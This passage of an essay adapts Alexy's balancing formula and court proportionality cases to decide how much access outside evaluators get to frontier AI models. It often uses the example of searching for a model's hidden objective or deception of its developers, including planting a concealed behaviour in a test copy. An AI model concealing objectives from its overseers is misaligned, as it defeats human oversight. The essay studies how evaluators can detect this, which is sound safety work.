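It would be fairer for each side to prove what it is in a position to know. The evaluator would state its question and give some reason to think that deeper access helps with questions of that kind. Published experiments, such as the manipulation results, would be enough. A provider that objects would then have to propose a specific alternative and show that it works on the model being evaluated. BSA's assertion that monitored interfaces would fully meet the AI Office's needs wouldn't qualify, because BSA gave no example.

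A provider could show this with a blind trial. It could train a copy of its model to hide a known behaviour, let the evaluator search for it with the milder access, and let a separate team search with the deeper access. If both succeed about equally often, the provider has a good argument for the milder access. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find, but it would be better evidence than either side usually has now. The trial would also take staff time. A neutral intermediary, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a way to protect both sides' secrets, could choose the behaviour and record the results.

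If the provider refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning that they treat the missing evidence as unfavourable to the company. Similarly, financial auditors who can't get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An evaluator of an AI model might report that they could not rule out a hidden objective because the provider withheld the activations. They shouldn't report that the model has one, since companies also refuse access for reasons unrelated to whether it does.

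An adverse inference has an effect only if the evaluator is allowed to publish it, so the right to report a refusal is worth securing in the contract before work begins. The Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand documents under Article 91, possibly including any comparison of access levels the provider has already made.

The evaluator also has to show that its security is adequate, because it knows more about that security than the provider does, and the risk of deeper access depends on it. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing the evaluator's security before access begins. An evaluator that refuses an assessment has little reason to object if the provider assumes its security is poor and insists on a more restrictive option.

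## Weighing the value of access against its risks

An evaluator and a provider may agree that no milder form of access would reveal as much, but still disagree about whether the access is worth its risks. They address that question in the last of the four steps, balancing. The best-known account of balancing comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who tried to show that judges can give reasons for each part of the decision.

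### The law of balancing

Alexy's basic rule in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) is the law of balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A judge therefore assesses how badly the measure harms one interest and how important it is to satisfy the other, then decides whether that importance justifies the harm.

Alexy grades both the interference with a right and the reasons for it as light, moderate or serious. In one of his examples, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court saw a duty to print health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with producers' freedom to carry on their trade, whereas a ban on all tobacco products would be a serious one. Because the interference was light and the great health risks of smoking gave strong reasons for it, the court called the outcome "obvious".

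Almost any aim sounds important if it is described broadly enough. Alexy avoids this problem by asking what would happen to the aim without the measure. The importance of tobacco warnings then depends on how much health would suffer without them, and the importance of an evaluator's access depends on how much worse the search for dangers would go without it.

Sometimes both sides of the balance get the same grade. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a court awarded him damages. The constitutional court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It found them disproportionate for "born Murderer", one of a series of joke names, because it thought that name did moderate harm at most. It upheld the damages for "cripple", which it thought did serious harm. In *Constitutional Rights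 and Proportionality*, Alexy describes this second result as a typical stalemate, in which the state may choose whether to take the measure.

When the value of access and its risks are equal, the choice therefore stays with whoever is entitled to make it. If the European Commission has demanded access, the demand stands. In a private agreement, the provider can refuse because it controls the model, unless the contract resolves ties in the evaluator's favor.

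### The weight formula

Alexy also expresses the rule as a formula, which adds two considerations to the grades:

W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

I is how seriously the decision affects each interest. It is 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious.

A is the abstract weight of the interest, meaning its importance apart from the facts of the case. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out.

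R is the reliability of the evidence about what the measure would do to each interest. It is 1 if the evidence is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is not evidently false. Alexy adds R because he thinks the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain the facts behind it must be.

Alexy puts the restricted right on top of the fraction, so a result above 1 means that the right prevails. For access, it is easier to put the gain (I1, A1 and R1) on top and the loss underneath. Access is then justified if the result is above 1 and unjustified if it is below 1, while exactly 1 is a tie. With the gain on top and equally reliable evidence on both sides, the tobacco warnings score 4/1, or 4.

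Each grade is double the one before because Alexy believes that a right gains strength more than proportionally as interference with it gets worse. He also describes a finer scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256. On that scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would be a harm of 256 weighed against a reason of 1. He stops at nine because people must understand a grade to defend it, and they couldn't understand one like "seriously slightly moderate."

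Each number stands for a claim that someone still has to argue for. A 4, for example, might mean that the theft of this model would do serious harm. Critics dispute whether such different things can be measured on one scale, and *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that Alexy's theory is representative of how the German court decides. But the formula doesn't have to describe what judges do to serve as a decision aid.

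It can also show how much a given quality of evidence can justify. The German court upheld the ban on cannabis even though it found the evidence for the ban's necessity only "maintainable", which corresponds to an R of 1/2. The case for the ban could therefore weigh at most 4 × 1/2, or 2. Because the interference with liberty was certain, Alexy infers that the court can't have considered it more than moderate.

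By the same arithmetic, if the abstract weights are equal and the evidence for the gain from an evaluator's access is only plausible, no gain is large enough to justify a burden that is both serious and certain. An evaluator who asks a company to take its main product offline for three months therefore needs better evidence of the gain than one who asks only for desk space and a user account.

### A worked example

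In this invented case, a provider plans to let a model work unsupervised on the company's own research. An external evaluator wants to find out whether the model is hiding an objective. The evaluator could study the model's activations through an interface at the provider's offices, or keep a copy of the weights on its own servers.

The value of access and its risks have equal abstract weight, which is reasonable because both concern public safety. A model's hidden objective could endanger the public, and so could a stolen model.

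The gain from either kind of access is serious (4), since without it a dangerous objective might go unnoticed. The evidence that access would help is plausible (1/2), because in published experiments, studying a model's internals helped with some models and hindered with others.

If thieves took the copy, the loss would be serious (4), and it is plausible (1/2) that they could get into the evaluator's servers. The interface takes staff time and reveals a little about the model's architecture, a loss that is light (1) but certain (1).

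| Access | Gain | Loss | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights, held off site | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 | Tie |
| Activations, through an on-site interface | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | Passes |
| The same interface, with weaker evidence of a gain | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | Tie |

The provider might argue for the weaker grade in the last row because the probes Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. If the provider wins that argument, the interface only ties, and the copy falls to 0.5 and fails. Since a difference of one grade in the evidence changes both outcomes, the parties would probably spend much of their time arguing about R.

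A regulator might still get the copy at 0.5, because Mougan and colleagues would reject an evaluation only if the imbalance is "manifest", and a single grade of difference may not be. Alexy accepts that a test that forbids only gross disproportion can fit in his theory as a form of discretion, but he leaves open whether that discretion is justified.

### Total and marginal weighing

The table compares each kind of access with no access. But the provider in the example is willing to offer the interface, so the copy should be judged by what it would add beyond the interface.

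Suppose a copy of the weights would let the evaluator run a few experiments that the interface doesn't support. The extra gain is light (1) and the evidence for it is plausible (1/2), so the gain scores 0.5. The extra loss is the risk of theft, which still scores 4 × 1/2, or 2. The ratio of gain to loss is 0.25, so the step from activations to weights clearly fails.

The same copy tied when compared with no access, because that calculation counted everything the evaluator could have learned from the interface anyway as a benefit of the copy. Weighing total value against total risk favours whoever asks for the most, because an evaluator can add almost any extra to a valuable request and the value of the rest will outweigh the added risk.

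The parties have to grade the extra gain separately, because subtracting one row of the table from another doesn't give the marginal result. Both gains are graded 4, so the difference would be zero, even though the copy does add something.

Israel's Supreme Court explained the difference in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004), a case about the route of the separation fence in the West Bank. The military commander wanted the fence to go around a mountain overlooking a main road. Retired officers proposed another route that would do less harm to the Palestinian villages nearby. The court accepted the commander's opinion that the officers' route was less secure. It therefore wasn't an equally effective alternative, and the commander's route passed the necessity step.

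The court then said that judges can balance in "absolute values", by comparing a measure's whole benefit with its whole harm, or in a "relative manner", by comparing the measure with an alternative that achieves somewhat less. It used the relative version and found that the extra security from the commander's route was "minute" compared with the extra injury. The route would cut off more than 13,000 farmers from thousands of dunams of their land (a dunam is 1,000 square metres). The court annulled the orders for that part of the fence.

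Canadian judges disagreed about the same point in *Hutterian Brethren*, the case about photographs on driving licences. The majority upheld the universal photo requirement after weighing its benefits for the integrity of the licensing system. Justice Abella, dissenting, considered what the province would gain from photographing the roughly 250 Hutterites who might want to drive. She found the gain slight, because more than 700,000 people in Alberta had no licence and so weren't in the photo database, and the province had exempted religious objectors for 29 years without evidence of harm. She found the harm to the colony severe. Their different methods only partly explain the disagreement, since the majority also thought that exemptions would create a real risk and that the colony could pay for other transport.

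Mougan and colleagues' balancing step, at least as written, weighs an evaluation's total informational value against its total burden. The copy in the example could therefore pass with a tie, even though nearly everything it offers is available with much less burden.

Marginal weighing also suits how the benefits of access accumulate. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, a request for every hidden layer would look strong if judged as a whole, even though the first layer provided nearly all the benefit.

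However, justifying access one layer at a time can mean stopping too early. In the same researchers' manipulation task, the middle layer was nearly useless, but the next one helped. An evaluator who had to justify each layer separately would probably have been refused the middle one and never reached the last. The parties should also compare larger jumps, here from one layer to all three.

Small steps can also favour the evaluator. Ten extensions, each with a light burden and a slightly larger benefit, could add up to access that nobody would have approved at the start. It is safer to require both the latest extension and the whole arrangement to pass the test.

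The alternative also has to exist. In *Beit Sourik* the court emphasised that the retired officers had proposed an actual route. If a provider argues that activations would be nearly as good as the weights but refuses to provide activations, the fair comparison is between the weights and whatever the evaluator would get instead.

This matters most if the parties read the necessity step strictly. The copy then passes that step because it reveals slightly more than the interface, and the parties reject it only in marginal balancing. Under Bilchitz's moderate version of necessity, they would already have compared the two options and could skip comparing them again in the balancing step.

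### Rare but catastrophic harm

R measures the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the harm. Insurers, for example, have excellent evidence that house fires are rare. The formula has no separate term for likelihood, whereas Mougan and colleagues list probability, severity and confidence as three different considerations.

Suppose a careless evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of having the model's weights stolen, and a careful one has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the evidence for both estimates is plausible, the formula gives the loss the same value in both cases: 4 for its seriousness times 1/2 for the plausible evidence. Yet the theft is a hundred times as likely with the careless evaluator. To reflect that difference, the provider would have to lower the seriousness grade for the careful evaluator, and the formula has no rule for how much to lower it.

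The three-grade scale also gives very different disasters the same score. A theft that costs the provider its lead over a competitor might score 4, which is the maximum, so a theft that helps someone start an epidemic can't score more. The nine-grade scale separates them but can give too much weight to a catastrophe with little evidence behind it. A catastrophe graded 256 still counts for 64 when the evidence is merely not evidently false, and the highest moderate grade is 32. Anyone who can describe a catastrophe could therefore override any moderate interest, however well established. Both sides can describe one, since the evaluator can point to a model that deceives its developers and the provider to a model obtained by terrorists.

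German law has a way of limiting such arguments. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht)'s *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) concerned computer searches of personal records for terrorist "sleepers" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court allowed such searches only where there was a specific danger to a high-ranking interest, such as a person's life or the security of the state, and held that a general threat of terrorism wasn't enough.

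One lower court had found it enough that particularly serious harm was "not excluded", and another had accepted a "distant possibility" of harm. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that these standards were too low. It required a "sufficient probability" of danger in the specific case, supported by facts.

Applied to access, this would rule out the weakest arguments for and against it, namely that we can't exclude a hidden objective in the model or a break-in at the evaluator, since that is true of every frontier model and every evaluator. These arguments would be stronger if the model had recently hidden its actions from its developers, or if hackers had just stolen a key from the evaluator.

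The German rule is too strict for a first look at a model, because evaluators often need some access before they can find specific facts. A lower threshold is also arguably fair, because a provider chose to build the model, while most people whose records the police search have done nothing to create the danger. A reasonable compromise would be to require specific facts only for the most intrusive access, such as a copy of the weights.

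The parties can also decide that some possible losses are too serious to weigh against any benefit. For example, if the theft of a model could contribute to mass deaths, they could agree that no copy leaves the provider. Alexy nearly supports such a rule when he writes that hardly any reason can justify an extraordinarily serious violation. But he is discussing harms that actually occur, and an absolute rule against a small risk is harder to defend. Such a rule is easiest to accept when the evaluator can run the same experiments on the provider's machines.

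### Harm to people outside the agreement

Alexy's formula compares two interests, and he notes that a case with more than two needs a longer version. Decisions about access nearly always involve more than two, such as trade secrets, public safety and the privacy of people in the training data.

Adding up the losses can let a minor burden decide the result. In the example, the copy would also take some staff time, a light but certain loss of 1. This would raise the total loss from 2 to 3 and lower the result from 1 to about 0.67, so the copy would fail because of a few days of paperwork. That seems wrong, but leaving out every small burden would also be wrong if there are many of them.

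Adding up harms can also lead to double counting. "Loss of trade secrets", "loss of competitive advantage" and "theft of the model" may all describe the same break-in, so a provider that lists them separately would count the same loss three times. It would be better to list the possible events first, and then grade all the consequences of each.

The people who would suffer most from a theft have no say in how much access is granted. A provider and an evaluator can agree on how to share the cost of a leaked trade secret, but neither can accept a risk of epidemics on behalf of everyone else. Each may underestimate that risk because it would bear only a small part of the harm. For dangerous models, someone with a duty to the public, such as a government security institute, should probably grade the severity of this loss.

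Weighing access against its risks is easier when the gain and the loss both concern public safety, because nobody has to compare safety with money or secrecy. The question is then whether the access would make a disaster more or less likely overall. That can be very hard to estimate, but it is a factual question that better evidence could settle.

Providers can cite public safety when their real worry is competitors. One way to test for this is to offer an arrangement that protects against theft but doesn't keep the model's internals secret from evaluators, such as full access on a guarded machine in the provider's own building. If the provider still objects, theft probably isn't the main reason. The objection may still be legitimate, but it should have the abstract weight of a commercial interest, not of public safety.

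### Small providers

Mougan and colleagues would assess a burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. The cost of a basic audit would be negligible for OpenAI but might be a tenth of a start-up's funds.

With a gain of 4 × 1/2, the audit scores 2 for a large company that would bear a light and certain burden, and 0.5 for a start-up that would bear a serious and certain one. The large company therefore has to accept the audit and the start-up doesn't, even if their models are equally dangerous. On its own, this would give developers a reason to put their riskiest models in small subsidiaries.

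The company's small size makes the evaluation more of a burden but doesn't reduce the harm the model could do, so it is a better reason to have someone else pay than to skip the evaluation. If a public fund or a large investor covered the cost, the start-up's burden would be light again and the audit would pass the proportionality test. Funding wouldn't remove the whole burden, because a company with eight engineers may not be able to spare two of them for a month.

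Mougan and colleagues also consider the provider's plans for releasing the model. If a company is going to publish the weights next month, the danger of theft is a weak argument against giving an evaluator an early copy. The company's loss might be rated light and certain, in which case this access passes the test with a result of 2. The exception is an evaluation meant to decide whether publication is safe, because a leak before the company has that answer could do the harm the evaluation is supposed to prevent.

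## The objection that balancing is indeterminate

The weight formula requires someone to grade every gain and loss as light, moderate or serious. Many legal philosophers doubt that anyone can do this in a principled way. Some say the competing interests share no common measure. Others say that the four steps make moral choices look technical, or that weighing case by case gives no guidance in advance and leaves rights weak. If they are right, a provider that loses the balancing step has little reason to accept the result.

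### Interests without a common measure

The best-known version of the first charge comes from *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises, Inc., et al* (1988). Bendix sued an Illinois company that had installed a boiler system at its factory in Ohio. Plaintiffs there normally had four years to bring such a claim, but that limit didn't protect an out-of-state company unless it appointed an agent in Ohio, which would have exposed it to lawsuits there on any subject. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed the rule's burden on interstate trade against Ohio's interests and struck it down.

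Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but rejected the weighing, which he compared to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Veel uses this comparison to introduce the problem in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*.

Scalia would still have struck down a state law that discriminated against interstate trade when no lawful purpose required it, so he kept something like the necessity step. If a lawful purpose did require the discrimination, he would have let Congress decide whether that purpose was worth the burden on trade. A private agreement on access has no equivalent of Congress, so if nobody weighs the interests, the provider decides.

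Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, also thinks judges often have to choose between interests with no common measure. He calls the resulting problems pathologies of proportionality, though he accepts they may be worth tolerating when courts protect human rights. He has argued that proportionality cannot and should not be a general ground for reviewing government decisions. Craig (2021) replies in *Reasonableness, proportionality and general grounds of judicial review* that the legal basis of this argument is mistaken.

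The usual answer to Scalia is that people can compare things without a common unit. Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian constitutional lawyer, distinguishes incommensurable interests, which no single unit can measure, from incomparable ones, which nobody can rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that Mozart was more creative than a talentless painter, although no unit measures creativity in both music and painting. Similarly, no unit measures both staff time and knowledge of a model's intentions, but any sensible provider would give up an afternoon to learn that its model was deceiving it.

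Balancing is also easier because the parties rarely have to compare values in the abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes comparisons between abstract values, such as liberty and equality, from comparisons between particular things that affect them, such as institutions. Whether safety is more important than secrecy may have no answer, but it is easier to decide whether a given evaluator should see a given set of activations for two weeks, because the amounts of safety and secrecy at stake may be very unequal.

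Grégoire Webber, a Canadian legal scholar, objects that judges seldom name the criterion they use to compare two interests. Alexy would answer that the criterion is constitutional importance, which is broad enough to cover almost anything. The parties to an access agreement can choose a narrower criterion, such as the effect on the risk of a major accident or attack. They can then leave out considerations that don't affect that risk, or weigh them separately.

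Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, avoids a common unit in another way, by comparing how fully each option satisfies each value. Suppose a copy of the weights would give an evaluator everything it wants but leave the provider with 30% of the security it wants, while an interface would give each side 90%. The parties can see, without converting information into security, that the interface is a better compromise. However, Chapman acknowledges that the public significance of these proportions remains a problem. A tenth of the desired security could be the difference between a minor leak and the theft of a dangerous model.

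*Comparison Excluding Commitments* argues that in some important policy decisions the relevant reasons don't fit on one scale, and that courts often fail to confront this. One cause is a commitment that rules out the comparison itself. A provider that has promised its users never to show their conversations to outsiders may feel that the promise settles the matter, however useful the conversations would be to evaluators, so giving the promise a grade of 2 would misdescribe the provider's position.

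Chang also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not exactly equal. Suppose an evaluator can't say whether it prefers two weeks with the activations or three months with an API, and still can't say when offered an extra day with the activations. If the original offers were exactly equal, the extra day should make the first one better. A tie in the weight formula may therefore cover a range of scores, and the parties shouldn't let a score of 1.05 decide a dispute one way if 0.95 would decide it the other way.

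### Moral choices behind the steps

The Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that balancing hides the central moral questions in human rights cases. In one of the judgments he criticised, the European Court of Human Rights considered a satirical film that Austria had seized because it would offend Catholics. The court weighed freedom of expression against the feelings of believers and upheld the seizure. Tsakyrakis objected that the court should first have asked whether a wish not to be offended by a film nobody had to watch could justify censorship at all.

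The same problem can arise with access, because the legitimate aim step examines the evaluator's purpose but none of the four steps checks whether the provider's reasons for refusing are legitimate. A provider that fears embarrassing findings could list the embarrassment as a moderate loss and weigh it against the search for a dangerous objective. The parties should also check the provider's reasons and exclude such losses before anyone grades them.

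Kai Möller of the London School of Economics, who defends proportionality, thinks Tsakyrakis defines balancing too narrowly. Möller counts it as balancing when judges reason openly about which interests deserve protection and why one should give way, not only when they measure which side feels more strongly. On his view, the test allows judges to ask these moral questions, and a judge who ignores them has applied it badly.

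Francisco Urbina, a Chilean legal philosopher, argues that this reply leads to another difficulty. If balancing means measuring quantities, it needs the common measure that Scalia said didn't exist. If it means open moral reasoning, it gives judges hardly any legal guidance, because they may consider anything and reach any conclusion that seems morally right. In a review of a book by the legal scholar Paul Yowell, Sigalet (2021) notes that Yowell similarly describes proportionality as an "extra-legal form of practical deliberation", and expects many critics of the book to dispute this.

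Urbina's argument is a serious objection to presenting the four steps as a calculation. It is less serious for a private decision aid, since an evaluator and a provider aren't exercising public power and may reason as freely as they like. But they want to know roughly what to expect, and they can predict very little from a promise to reason carefully.

Alexy replies that balancing is rational if the person doing it can give reasons for each grade. Critics can then reject a particular grade instead of the whole decision. In the earlier example of the copied weights, the evaluator and the provider could agree that a hidden objective would be a serious danger and still disagree about whether activations would reveal it. They would then know which experiment to run next. Giving reasons for each grade doesn't guarantee agreement, but it is more useful than just stating that access is "appropriate".

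Structured reasons can also conceal how someone decided. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) cites research suggesting that US district courts write more complex reasons to hide disagreement with the Supreme Court. A provider could do the same by adding twenty pages of grades to a refusal it had already decided on. As a precaution, each side could write down its grades, and the evidence that would change them, before it learns what result they produce.

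### Guidance in advance and the strength of rights

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that judges who treat rights as values to be weighed have no rational standard for weighing them, and so decide arbitrarily or follow customary priorities without noticing. He also thought that a right should work as a barrier against public policy, and that it loses this force if a sufficiently useful policy can outweigh it. Webber similarly argues that if any weightier interest can override a person's right, we learn little about what others may do to that person from knowing that they have it.

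Some supporters of proportionality accept part of this description. Perju quotes one of them, Mattias Kumm, who wrote that "having a right does not confer much on the rights holder". The person has a claim to a justification, which may or may not succeed.

Alexy answers Habermas with easy cases such as the tobacco warnings. If nearly everyone agrees on those, balancing isn't always arbitrary. This is a good reply to the claim that balancing never has a rational standard, but easy cases can't show that it has one in hard cases.

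Treating rights as absolute barriers doesn't avoid the hard choices either. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers on board, and refused to weigh their dignity against the number of lives that might be saved on the ground. But somebody still had to decide that shooting down the plane violates dignity while, for example, ordering soldiers into a battle they may not survive doesn't. Under an absolute rule, people make the moral choice when they define what the rule forbids. That can be an improvement, because they make the choice once, in public and before they know who will benefit.

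In decisions about evaluator access, the worry about weak rights applies mainly to people outside the agreement. A large company's interest in secrecy is not much like human dignity, and weighing it against public safety is not disturbing. The privacy of people whose medical records are in the training data is a better candidate for a fixed rule, such as a ban on copying identifiable records out of the provider's systems, because those people can't argue their side in each negotiation.

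The lack of guidance may be a bigger problem for access decisions than it is in court. Lawyers can predict how a court will balance two interests partly because they can read its past decisions. Access decisions are mostly confidential, so each evaluator has few precedents to work from. Providers and evaluators could improve this with little effort by publishing short reasons for granting or refusing each kind of access, without the technical details.

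### Experiments on proportionality judgments

Whether the test constrains the people who use it is partly a factual question. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) report what they describe as the first experiment on it. In June and July 2013, they asked 331 Israeli legal experts to judge a military plan to kill two suspected terrorists. Half were master's students in law, and the others worked in the public or private sector.

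Each expert read one of 16 versions of the plan, chosen at random. Each version paired one of four goals with one of four levels of risk to other people. The goals ranged from punishing a past rocket attack to stopping two commanders from launching a deadlier one. In the riskiest version, the targets were in a car in Gaza City, perhaps with other passengers. In the least risky, they were on a motorcycle in an unpopulated area and the army had no way to arrest them. The experts answered a yes-or-no question for each of the four steps and then rated the plan's proportionality from 1 to 6.

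The facts made a difference. An expert was 20 percentage points more likely to approve the plan if it aimed to prevent an attack instead of punishing one, and about 24 points more likely if the car was outside the city. But political views made a larger difference. With everything else held at its average, the probability of approval was 90.9% for experts on the right, 78.1% for those in the centre and 52.1% for those on the left. (On this question, left and right in Israel mostly mean dovish and hawkish.)

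Experts on both sides responded to the facts in much the same way and differed mainly in how willing they were to approve such a plan in the first place. If people who assess access behave similarly, a security engineer and an evaluator might both change their grades in response to new evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

The experts were also less sensitive to some facts than the theory requires. Their judgments did not measurably differ between cases where the earlier attack had injured two people and cases where it had killed three, although the importance of the aim is half of what they were supposed to balance. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered rocket attacks too random for past deaths to be informative.

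The researchers expected that answering all four questions would reduce the influence of politics, but that influence was, if anything, slightly larger for the full test than for the balancing question alone. Experts were less likely to approve a plan under the full test, but this was bound to happen, because a plan that must pass all four questions can't pass more often than one that must pass only the last.

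This result is weaker evidence against the test than it may seem. Every participant answered the same questions in the same order and gave the overall rating last, so no group judged the plan without first going through the steps. The experiment therefore shows that experts who go through the steps still disagree along political lines, but it doesn't show whether they would have disagreed more or less without them. It also concerned one of the most divisive subjects in Israeli politics, and few people have equally strong loyalties about whether evaluators should get access to a model's gradients.

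Later experiments had more encouraging results for trained users. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, Van Aaken and Sarel (2022) gave administrative judges, law students and other students differently worded descriptions of legal cases. In the 2025 revision, they report that the wording had minimal influence on the judges' proportionality judgments. The same judges were still susceptible to other psychological effects in decisions unrelated to proportionality.

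Van Aaken and Sarel credit legal training and experience with reducing the influence of wording. An AI company's security team and an outside evaluator usually have neither, so the wording of an access request may influence them more than it would influence judges. For example, "the evaluator may read the model's activations" and "the provider exposes the model's internals" can describe the same arrangement.

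Two experiments also offer some evidence about how to reduce bias. In *Ideological bias in constitutional judgments* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, Kantorowicz and Weinshall, 2022), participants making decisions about the right to demonstrate favoured their own political group. Signing a promise beforehand to be impartial or to prioritise constitutional rights encouraged them not to treat other groups worse. Temporarily hiding information had no clear effect. A signed promise to apply the same standard to every provider would take an evaluator almost no effort, although nobody has tested whether it works for disputes about access.

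Engel and colleagues asked whether legal doctrine can constrain AI models that assist judges. They had seven language models predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide cases on freedom of assembly, and what reasons it would give. Their predictions were substantially closer to the court's actual decisions and reasoning when the models could retrieve relevant passages from the court's own guide, or a map of how its legal concepts fit together. The study used only 13 test cases, proportionality is just one part of the doctrine, and agreement with the court doesn't mean the court was right. Still, the result suggests that a detailed guide with past examples can make decisions more consistent, which is another reason to publish decisions about access.

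### Comparing information with the risk of theft

No experiment can determine how much dignity is worth a given amount of security. But the informational value of access and the risk of theft are easier to compare when both concern public safety, because that comparison is mostly factual.

Two careful assessors with exactly the same values could still disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copy of the weights would let an evaluator detect half of the dangerous hidden objectives that would otherwise go unnoticed, but would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft. Both assessors think that a theft and an undetected objective would be equally bad.

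| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous objective that would otherwise go unnoticed | 2 in 100 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Reduction in that chance with the copy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Added chance of theft | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Conclusion | Benefit is ten times the risk | Risk is ten times the benefit |

The assessors disagree about a fact, but their disagreement may last for years. There are no reliable statistics on how often frontier models acquire dangerous hidden objectives, and each assessor can defend a wide range of estimates.

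They may also disagree about what the provider would do with the result. Information prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If the company would release the model whatever the evaluator found, giving the evaluator a copy would add a risk of theft and prevent very little harm, unless the evaluator could warn the public or a regulator. A provider can therefore make access easier to justify by committing to delay the release if the evaluator finds certain things.

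Some disagreements would remain even with perfect statistics. One assessor may give extra weight to a disaster that nobody can reverse, such as the theft of model weights, which criminals could then copy indefinitely. Another may think it worse for a company to harm the public with its own model than for a thief to do so with a stolen copy. Once trade secrets or the privacy of people in the training data are also at stake, assessors again have to compare different kinds of value.

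### Fixed tiers of access

Setting access tiers in advance would leave less to judgment. For example, a rule could give evaluators fine-tuning access and activations on the provider's own computers once a model can carry out a complete cyberattack on a test network. Charnock and colleagues propose access levels that could serve as the tiers, but someone would have to add the conditions for reaching each one.

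Engel and colleagues cite research suggesting that rules discipline judges more than open-ended standards do. Tiers would probably have the same advantage over balancing. A provider could build the secure workspace before it needed one, and a small evaluator would get the same access as a famous one without negotiating for it. A refusal would also be easy to recognise.

Drafting the tiers doesn't require a common measure of value. Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, argues that lawmakers can make many rational choices between objectives they can't measure against each other, and that incommensurability rules out only dogmatism and undue righteousness. The drafters would still be balancing, but they would do it once for a whole class of models.

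Because a tier applies to a whole class of models, a mistake in setting it does more harm. Too much access exposes every model in the class to unnecessary risk, and too little leaves all of them poorly tested. Tiers also become outdated. Evaluation methods can change within months, so a rule that withholds activations because today's tools are unreliable could soon be wrong. Companies may also keep a model just below a threshold or choose a qualifying test on which it does badly. An expiry date would help with outdated rules, and having someone other than the provider run the qualifying test would help with manipulation.

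### A presumption and a burden of proof

Cen and Alur suggest limiting discretion in a different way, by treating an evaluation as a statistical hypothesis test. The parties first express the requirement as a number, g(f), and a model f complies if g(f) is zero or less. For example, if a model may give dangerous help in response to at most 1% of a certain kind of request, g(f) is its true rate of dangerous help on those requests minus 1%.

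The parties then choose a presumption, either that the model complies or that it doesn't, which holds unless the evidence shows otherwise. They set a tolerance, which is how often the test may wrongly reject that presumption. They also need assumptions about where the evidence comes from, for example that the test requests are a random sample of the relevant kind.

Suppose an evaluator sends 500 such requests and the tolerance is 5%. The number of dangerous replies then determines the result as follows:

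| Dangerous replies | If the parties presume compliance | If they presume non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 to 9 | Passes | Fails |
| 10 or more | Fails | Fails |

Whether a model that gives six dangerous replies to 500 requests passes or fails depends only on the presumption. More evidence narrows the range of observed rates in which the presumption decides the result, from 0.4% to 1.8% with 500 requests to only about 0.8% to 1.2% with 5,000.

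The presumption also affects how much access a provider has reason to offer. Cen and Alur give the example of a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits must use enough data to be "statistically significant", but the law doesn't specify which presumption applies. If auditors presume a tool is fair, an employer gains by releasing as little data as possible, because limited evidence can't overturn the presumption. If they presume it is unfair, the employer needs to release enough data to prove otherwise.

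The wording also causes a problem because a statistical test can produce significant evidence against a presumption but never in favour of it. If auditors presume that a tool is fair and it is, they could keep requesting data indefinitely without getting a significant result.

Once the parties have made these choices, deciding how much access the evaluator needs is largely a matter of statistics. Ordinary black-box access is enough for a limit of 1%, but for a limit of one in a million, an evaluator who presumes non-compliance would need about three million requests with no dangerous replies. Log-probabilities can reveal very rare replies with far fewer requests, so the evaluator would have a specific reason to ask for grey-box access. The provider could avoid granting it by allowing the three million requests.

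This method is more precise than balancing, but it covers fewer questions. Nobody has a measure of how far a model conceals an objective, or reliable assumptions about how such a model would behave under questioning. The method also identifies the evidence an evaluator needs, but not whether getting it is worth the risk of theft. Someone still has to justify the 1% limit and the 5% tolerance. Setting the tolerance is as much a moral choice as a statistical one, because a stricter tolerance for false alarms lets more of the dangerous models through unless the evaluator gets more evidence.

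Cen and Alur also warn about repeated tests. If an evaluator tests 20 independent properties with a tolerance of 5% each, a model that only just complies on all of them has up to a 64% chance of failing at least one. The evaluator can correct for this if it knows the number of tests beforehand, but an investigator who follows up each suspicious answer with a new question doesn't know that number.

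The method therefore works best for a fixed list of measurable limits. Fixed tiers are most useful for access that providers must prepare long in advance. An open-ended search for hidden objectives still needs case-by-case balancing, but a presumption agreed in advance can settle the inconclusive cases.

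## How courts use the test and which step decides cases

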